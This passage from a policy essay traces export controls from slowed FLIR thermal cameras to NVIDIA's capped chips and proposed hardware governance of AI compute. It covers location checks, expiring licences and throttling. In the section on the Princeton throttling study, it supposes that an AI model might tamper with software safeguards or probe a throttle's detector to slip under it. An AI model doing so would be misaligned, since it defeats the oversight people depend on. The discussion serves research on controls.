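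They also had a reason not to unlock the frame rate. In November 2013, Psi (2013) warned the thread's other members that a supplier who was relaxed about the resolution hack might change its mind if someone got 30 or 60 frames a second working, because it would then be shipping fast cameras under the rules for slow ones. The resolution hack did not create this problem, because an E4 with an E8's resolution was still a 9 Hz camera and the exception has no resolution limit. An American who sold a frame-rate unlock to a customer in Germany would have needed a licence for the software itself.

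The E4 case is therefore weaker evidence about demand than it first appears. Low demand, harder engineering and fear of losing the supply all had the same effect, and the thread doesn't show how much each mattered. Prices don't settle the question either, because the E4 had no faster version to compare it with. FLIR's E40 ran at 30 frames a second, but it belonged to a separate range, which mikeselectricstuff described as even more expensive than the E8, and its buyers were also paying for other features. In *Thermal cameras?*, a drone hobbyist mentions that Seek Thermal sold one of its phone cameras in 9 Hz and 15 Hz versions, but doesn't give either price.

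### Foreign makers and the changes to the rule

The main objection to the American controls is that buyers abroad can get faster cameras from non-American suppliers. BIS accepted part of this argument in 2009, citing the growing number of foreign suppliers and the licensing policies of other governments. It dropped the ordinary licence requirement for faster cameras of up to 60 Hz and 111,000 elements sold to 36 countries, including Japan, South Korea and most of Europe, as long as the buyer did not intend to build them into another product. BIS (2009) told the press that the change would let American companies compete more effectively in their major markets.

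BIS expected it to save exporters 1,750 hours of paperwork a year. BIS estimated 70 minutes per application, which works out to about 1,500 applications, so foreign customers were evidently buying a lot of cameras with frame rates above 9 Hz. GPS makers had no comparable civilian market for receivers that worked above 1,000 knots.

The same rule tightened controls on military use by requiring a licence to re-export foreign-made military equipment containing one of the faster American cameras, however small the camera's share of the equipment's value.

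Other governments apply similar controls. In a later rule in the Federal Register (2012), BIS revised its camera entries to match changes agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty states coordinate their export controls on arms and goods with military uses. China is not a member, and competition from Chinese makers has become the main argument against the controls.

Reader comments on Hackaday's *Tearing Down And Hacking The T2S+ Thermal Camera* (2025), about a Chinese model, show how bitter the dispute has become. One reader accused FLIR of deliberately using export rules to keep its prices high and its performance "abysmal" until Chinese manufacturers stepped in. Another, responding to enthusiasm for such cameras, warned that buyers were funding technology that might soon injure Western soldiers and civilians. The two complaints are compatible, because if the controls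 pushed customers towards Chinese cameras, they may have helped fund the technology that the second reader feared.

The accusation against FLIR is harder to accept in its current form. FLIR also lost sales because of the export rules, and it chose the E4's low resolution, which the rules never required.

In 2016 BIS proposed broader controls on infrared equipment and software, along with changes to the treatment of 9 Hz cameras. According to the final rule, *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, many commenters objected that the proposals were too strict and didn't account for what foreign companies already sold. BIS amended some of the proposals in response and kept the 9 Hz exception.

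In February 2024 BIS loosened the military end-user rule. Until then, an exporter who knew that a 9 Hz camera was going to a foreign military needed a licence for every country except Canada. The new rule, published in the Federal Register, removed that requirement for a group of allied countries. BIS's reasons included the global commercial availability of such products and a wish to give American companies "a level playing field with foreign competitors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes, Adds Controls for Cameras, Systems, Components Exports* (2024). The threshold of 9 frames a second did not change, so 6A993.a still covers the slow cameras and 6A003 the fast ones.

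In a February 2026 settlement involving both classes of camera, FLIR's successor, Teledyne FLIR, admitted 19 violations and agreed to pay $1 million, according to BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*. Eight of the violations were shipments of 6A993.a cameras during 2024 to a Hong Kong address that the government had listed because of its links to the transshipment of sensitive goods to Russia. The company's screening software had failed to flag the address. The cameras' low frame rate exempted them from the stricter licensing, but not from the restrictions on shipping to that address.

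Another violation concerned a faster camera. In 2018 FLIR and a Chinese drone manufacturer were developing the Zenmuse XT2, a drone camera assembled in Europe around a FLIR camera that needed a licence for export to China. American rules would not apply to the finished product if controlled American parts made up no more than 25 percent of its value. A $1,000 part, for example, would have to go into a product worth at least $4,000. The two companies agreed on a "market collaboration fee", partly to raise the finished camera's price enough to meet this limit, and BIS treated this as evasion.

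Neither company needed to patch a slow camera, because FLIR already made fast ones. The obstacle was the licence, so they worked on the price.

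## Caps on AI chips: export versions and proposed designs

FLIR could sell a slow camera freely or a fast one under licence, and NVIDIA has faced much the same choice with AI chips since 2022. It first sold Chinese customers slower versions of its best chips. When American officials changed the threshold, NVIDIA designed a new chip to stay under it. Researchers and some lawmakers have also proposed a different kind of cap that a government could switch on or tighten after the chip has left the factory.

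### A threshold on the links between chips

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips. Each handles part of the calculation and keeps exchanging results with the others, so slow links can leave fast chips waiting. In October 2022 BIS published its first rule for AI chips in the Federal Register. The rule required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip met both of these conditions:

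- a processing score of 4,800 or more, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation;
- a data rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to and from other chips, not counting memory.

As with the old GPS test, a maker could avoid the restrictions if its chip failed either condition. The A100 scored 4,992, so cutting its arithmetic speed by 4 percent would have put it under 4,800. The newer H100 scored about 15,800 and would have needed a 70 percent cut. NVIDIA instead slowed the links on both chips and kept the arithmetic that AI uses at full speed. The slower versions were the A800, announced in November 2022, and the H800, which followed in 2023.

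| Chip | Links between chips | Links plus connection to the host computer | Processing score | Licence for China, October 2022 rule | Licence for China, October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 664 GB/s | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 464 GB/s | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | 1,028 GB/s | About 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | 528 GB/s | About 15,800 | No | Yes |

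NVIDIA told reporters that buyers could not program the A800 to exceed the limit. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS put too much weight on link speed, because a maker could understate it or sell chips with "configurable" speeds that the buyer could adjust later. It also argues that BIS underestimated how far a company could get with the wasteful but workable approach of using a larger number of weaker chips.

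### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The run took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip per hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek's servers held eight chips each, so the run covered 256 servers. The export cap slowed only the links inside a server, not the separate network cards that carry data between servers. DeepSeek's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the company fitted each server with eight fast network cards to make up for the slower internal links. According to the 2024 report, a chip could send 160 GB/s to a neighbour in its own server and 50 GB/s to a chip in another one.

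V3 is a "mixture of experts". Much of the model consists of specialised parts called experts, and each token (a word or piece of a word) uses only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel. DeepSeek's engineers reduced the cost of that traffic in several ways:

- They let each token go to at most four servers. The token crossed the network once for each server and then reached the experts there over the faster internal links.
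- They reserved 20 of each chip's 132 cores for moving data between servers, and wrote some of that code in PTX, a language closer to the hardware than the one most programmers use.
- They arranged the schedule so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit.
- They sent tokens as 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones, which halved the traffic.

The reserved cores were 15 percent of each chip, which gives a rough idea of how much computing capacity DeepSeek used for communication. This share doesn't measure the effect of the cap, since a cluster of H100s would also have had to move data between 256 servers, and most of these methods save time on any hardware. DeepSeek later turned V3 into R1, a model trained to reason step by step, with about 147,000 more chip-hours on H800s, according to its 2025 paper in *Nature*. Like Tencent's engineers with the H20, DeepSeek's engineers used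 the capped chips more efficiently, without restoring the missing link speed.

### From slower links to slower arithmetic

BIS dropped the link test in a rule that the Federal Register published on 25 October 2023. A processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence, so the rule covered both the A800 and the H800. BIS also set lower thresholds for chips with high performance for their area, which stopped a maker from selling one large chip as several small ones.

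NVIDIA then designed the H20 for China. Its score was 2,368, below the 2,400 at which the new rule's lower tier began for a chip of its size. The H20 had about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but its full link speed of 900 GB/s, because BIS no longer counted links. Within a year, NVIDIA had moved the cap from link speed to arithmetic speed.

The government told NVIDIA in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence too, then changed its position in July. In January 2026 BIS ended its default of refusing licences to sell China chips about as fast as the H200, and began to review applications case by case. The H200 is an uncapped chip with the same processing score as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's. For chips of that class, officials now relied on reviewing each sale, and NVIDIA had less reason to make a slower version.

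Performance thresholds still determined which chips needed an export licence in April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the controls, but they have no effect on chips that have already been smuggled. The same month, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market had already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint.

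### Checking where a chip is

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the US Congress. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require chipmakers to build security mechanisms into high-performance AI chips before exporting them. These might include periodic location checks in which the chip contacts a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

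A location check can rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with its private key, and the server times the reply. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

d = 150 · t kilometres

because light covers 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to go there and back. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 km. It can't be in China, whose southern coast is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. Several servers together narrow the area down.

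An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so delaying only makes the chip look farther away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the timing fails to rule that out. But internet routes are indirect and congested, so an honest owner's chip may also look too far away. If the regulator corrects for typical delays, a private line that is faster than the public internet can make a chip seem closer than it is. The method also depends on keeping the private key from the owner, since a second device with the same key could answer from somewhere else.

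Ansari expects the software version of this check to need engineering work but no new research, and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

A check of this kind only reports a location. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* proposed that governments require new AI chips to prove their location in order to work at all. That would make the check a performance cap triggered by location, much as a GPS receiver's cap is triggered by speed.

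### Limits on total computation

Regulators often use the total number of calculations in a training run as a rough guide to how capable a model will be. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. One proposal is to build a limit into the chip, which would count its own operations and stop after a set number.

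Limiting large runs chip by chip is difficult because each chip does only a small share of the work. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If 2,048 chips share a run of 10²⁵ operations, each performs about 5 × 10²¹. A single H100 working at full speed on ordinary jobs for a year performs about 3 × 10²², more than six times as many. A simple limit on each chip's total operations that stopped the run would therefore also stop the ordinary user within two months.

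Computation has to be counted per model rather than per chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that does this, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The maker seals the AI chip in a tamper-resistant box with a small supervising processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. When the chip passes on an intermediate result, the supervising processor attaches a receipt for the computation that went into it. The next chip's supervising processor adds that chip's share, and the final receipt gives the total for the whole model.

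A developer might still divide a large project into jobs that look separate. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider this an important gap and want inspections and limits on cluster size to cover it. The limit itself also needs constant revision, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations.

### Licences that run out

An operating licence caps a chip until a regulator renews its permission. (This is a digital key that the chip reads, and has nothing to do with the export licence on paper.) O'Gara and colleagues describe the parts, which fit together as follows:

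1. A meter in the chip counts use, for instance in clock cycles.
2. The regulator issues a licence for a certain amount of use. The licence names one chip, carries a serial number and has the regulator's cryptographic signature.
3. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence is for that chip, and rejects any serial number it has already passed.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

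The chip's identity stops owners from sharing a licence, and the serial number stops them from using it twice. The scheme needs no internet connection, because somebody can carry the licence to the data centre on a memory stick. A shorter allowance gives the regulator tighter control but creates more work. If each licence lasts a month, a data centre with 100,000 chips needs over 3,000 new licences a day.

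Ansari mentions a design from RAND in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. At that speed, DeepSeek's 57-day run would take more than 15 years.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argues that makers could add such a scheme to existing chips within a year through new firmware, if the chips already verify their firmware, reject old versions and have secure memory. NVIDIA's public documents suggest that the H100 meets these conditions. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger version for future chips, because firmware has single points of failure that a skilled attacker could target. Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip would each check independently for a valid licence. According to Ansari, each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent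 of an H100's transistors.

CNAS proposed a dedicated security module that would stop the chip from running without current firmware and, where required, a current licence. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to harden the technology. In the meantime, they could put an early firmware version on chips bound for countries where smuggling was likely.

### Limits on connecting chips

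Another group of designs revives the idea behind the October 2022 rule. A chipmaker could let a fixed group of chips communicate at full speed but restrict their connections to everything else. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version, in which chips identify one another cryptographically and a regulator sets how many may connect.

One proposal would allow less than 1 GB/s outside the group, according to Ansari. DeepSeek's chips had 50 GB/s between servers, so this cap would be far harsher than the H800's. But newer training methods need less bandwidth. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which models reached comparable quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such project, the computers synchronised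 only once every 38 minutes. Frontier models are much larger, and it is unclear whether these methods can work at that scale.

The table compares the designs by how hard they are to tamper with and how close they are to use.

| Design | Resistance to tampering, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues | Research needed, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
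| Limit on total computation, in a sealed box | High | Several years | Needs research and development |
| Expiring licence | Low in firmware | Within a year in firmware | Near-term on existing security features, but needs research to withstand determined attackers |
| Limit on connections | Medium | Less than a year | Near-term for limits in the data centre, speculative for limits in the chip |

The designs that are easiest to introduce are also the easiest to defeat. Treaty proposals draw on all of these designs. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU*. Five included restrictions on bandwidth or delay between chips, four included remote kill switches and three included firmware licences.

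### The Princeton study of throttling

All of these caps apply to a chip owner who breaks a rule. In July 2026, a Princeton team considered a case in which the owner may be honest but the AI system running on the chip is not. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) argue that a capable model with broad access to its host computer might tamper with any software safeguard. Shutting the chip down would stop the model, but also everything else on the chip, which is a serious drawback if the alarm may be false. They wanted a control that could slow AI work gradually while the chip kept running.

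They used AccelSim, a program that simulates a graphics chip cycle by cycle, and set it up as an NVIDIA A100. The main tests used the large matrix multiplications that take up most of a language model's running time. Ma and Forzani tested the model's two phases, reading the user's text and writing the answer, separately. They tried ten controls, cutting each resource in steps to one-eighth of normal or making a delay up to eight times as long. Four did best:

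- **Cache size.** The cache is fast memory that all the chip's cores share. The control stops the chip from putting new data in part of it.
- **Cache delay.** The chip holds each request to the cache for extra cycles.
- **Cache bandwidth.** The cache sends at most one reply every so many cycles.
- **Core memory access.** Each core also has a small memory of its own, divided into banks. The control lets the core use fewer banks at once.

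The table gives the loss of speed at the deepest cut. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, so the number of added flip-flops roughly measures the extra hardware a maker would need.

| Control | Loss when reading text | Loss when writing an answer | Added flip-flops | Time to settle when reading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 | About 80,000 cycles |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 | Not applicable |
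| Cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 | 5,000–7,000 cycles |
| Core memory access | 63% | 17% | 0 | About 5,000 cycles |

No single control slows both phases heavily, so a chip would need at least two, such as cache size for reading and cache delay for writing. Ma and Forzani put the cost at under about 10,000 flip-flops for each control, which two of their designs slightly exceed. That hardly matters on a chip with 54 billion transistors. Even the slowest response is quick: 80,000 cycles at the A100's 1,410 MHz take about 57 microseconds. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a slip.)

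Slowing the clock of the chip's internal network slowed text reading even more, by 87 percent, but Ma and Forzani rejected it because it would slow everything. They tested the four controls they chose on six other kinds of program, including scientific computing and graphics. These programs lost far less speed than the language model, except for one physics simulation that also relied on core memory. Switching off some of the cores, by contrast, slowed nearly every program.

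They also tried the controls in pairs. If two controls acted independently, the remaining speed would be

P(ab) / P = [P(a) / P] · [P(b) / P]

where P is normal performance, P(a) and P(b) are performance with one control on, and P(ab) is performance with both. Two controls that each halve the speed should leave a quarter of it. Most pairs left more than that, because once one part of the chip is the bottleneck, slowing another part makes less difference. A few left less. A smaller cache sends more requests to main memory, for example, so slowing main memory as well did disproportionate harm when the model was reading text.

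The simulations are good evidence that the controls would be cheap and selective, but they covered running a model, not training one, and nobody has built the circuits into a real chip. Ma and Forzani estimated the effect on whole models by adding up simulated parts, using dimensions from three models, including DeepSeek-V3. They expect the pattern to hold on newer chips, though the exact losses would differ. An owner with spare chips could also make up for a slowdown, since five chips throttled by 80 percent do the work of one unthrottled chip.

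Ma and Forzani's design depends mainly on two assumptions, that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, even an attacker who has the chip in hand, and that no software can reach the controls. They leave it to others to work out when to switch the controls on. The trigger could be a detector inside the chip or a signed message from a trusted authority. Miners first got round the limiter on NVIDIA's gaming cards by evading its detector, keeping just below the level that set it off. A throttle with a detector that a model could probe in the same way would have the same problem, however well the maker had protected the circuits.

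### Which designs resist a determined owner

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and found that the most mature ones, such as cloud companies' records and physical inspections, do not cap the chip. Every cap built into the chip still needed research or was speculative. Ansari considers "tamper-proof" the wrong standard because whether a chip can be tampered with depends on who is trying.

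A company that wants to avoid fees or paperwork will mostly look for software flaws. Signed firmware and the other protections already on chips like the H100 can counter this if makers use them properly. But chip makers designed those protections for cloud computing, where the owner of the hardware is trusted and the customers are not, so they do little against an owner who attacks the chip physically.

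A well-funded group outside government could attempt some physical attacks with equipment that anyone can buy. Ansari has doubts about how well the design with thousands of security blocks would resist them. Because the blocks are spread out, no single failure disables the cap, but each block may be too small for the defences that makers of bank cards have had to add. The sealed box looks better because its maker can concentrate the defences in one place, but all the protection then depends on that one barrier. Ansari rates a third option, adapting the counters that chips already have for finding faults, as the weakest against a hostile owner.

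A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat any of these designs on a single chip. Doing the same to thousands of chips would be too expensive to make sense, so Ansari is more worried that a state might corrupt the design or manufacture of an entire production run.

Ansari therefore recommends making chips that show when someone has interfered with them. Inspectors could then catch a cheating government, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted material. This works for a treaty whose members accept inspections, but it does much less about smuggled chips, because the people holding them won't submit them for inspection.

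As a simpler fallback, Koopmanschap and Barten propose keeping every AI chip in a monitored building, so that the authorities can cut the building's power. The hard part is finding the chips. They cite estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A cap on new chips would not affect existing ones, just as NVIDIA's mining limiter did not affect cards already sold. O'Gara and colleagues think designs that makers can add to existing chips are especially valuable for this reason.

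Time is also short. Ansari allows up to four years for development and four more before enough chips have the new hardware. Governments can require the hardware only while a few companies in a few countries make the most advanced chips, and Ansari thinks they could lose that leverage between about 2032 and 2036.

### What advocates take from GPS and mining

Supporters of these designs point out that chip makers already restrict their products. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) says there is "ample precedent" for companies that lock and unlock hardware remotely. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock extra functions on a processor. Data centres accept the arrangement, which shows that the technology works at commercial scale. But a developer who has lost the use of its AI chips has a much stronger motive to fight the lock than a customer who dislikes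 Intel's price and can do without the extra function or buy another processor.

*New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes NVIDIA's mining limiter as a rule enforced by standard hardware security features and infers that engineers could build similar systems to verify how people use AI chips. The limiter does show that a company can recognise one kind of work and slow it without much harm to others. But it is poor evidence of security, because miners had restored full speed on most cards while Ethereum mining was still profitable.

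In *GPS and the Limits of Control*, Porteous and Kaplan (2026) draw lessons for AI from Selective Availability, the deliberate error in the public GPS signal, and not from the speed and altitude limits in receivers. They argue that the error was useful while GPS was new and gave the Pentagon time to develop better tools, such as jamming in a chosen area. It lost its effect because correction stations could remove it, which engineers could have foreseen. The encrypted military signal held up much better because outsiders could not use it at all.

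Porteous and Kaplan conclude that a general restriction on AI can gain time, but that refusing service to particular users would last longer. They also want governments to plan what will replace a restriction, as the Pentagon eventually did. They admit that AI has no single operator like the one that runs the GPS satellites. The Pentagon could end the error everywhere in one night because it controlled the signal. A regulator would have similar power over chips with expiring licences, but not over a chip like the H800 once the buyer had received it.

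### Objections and replies

If a chip can be controlled remotely, the wrong party may gain control of it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building in kill switches would help hackers.

CNAS had replied to this kind of objection in 2024, arguing that governing chips does not require secret monitoring because the user can prove particular facts, such as how much computation a job took, without revealing the data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says they would only extend security features that chips already have and add no new weakness in the hardware. In reply to trade associations that call the technology untested, it notes that NVIDIA has described software location checks as "technically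 feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100s.

These replies are convincing for a check that only reports where a chip is, but they do not answer the objection that the power to shut chips down remotely is itself dangerous. Ansari expects countries that import chips to reject a switch held by the United States, however secure it is. Some designs would require several governments to approve a shutdown or a renewal, but nobody has worked out in detail which governments these would be or what would happen if one failed to respond.

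Chip makers also fear losing customers. CNAS counters that broad export bans already lose American companies sales, and that a chip that enforces its own conditions might be safe enough to sell where the law now forbids it. It proposed that the government promise companies access to certain markets if they build in the security features. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* makes a similar case for firmware licences. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious. They think officials would need extremely high confidence in the mechanism before lifting existing controls, and that it is more likely to help other countries avoid new ones.

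Customers may also turn to foreign chips, as some camera buyers did. *Where the Chips Fall* points to Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone of September 2023, whose Chinese-made processor was more advanced than American controls on chip-making were meant to allow. Ansari cites a game-theory model in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up a rival's industry, while very loose ones invite evasion. CNAS's answer is that a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so a small agreement could cover all of them. This argument has weakened since January 2024, because each year of progress in China's chip industry leaves more of the market outside such an agreement. Buyers who object to an American licence in the chip also have one more reason to choose a Chinese chip.
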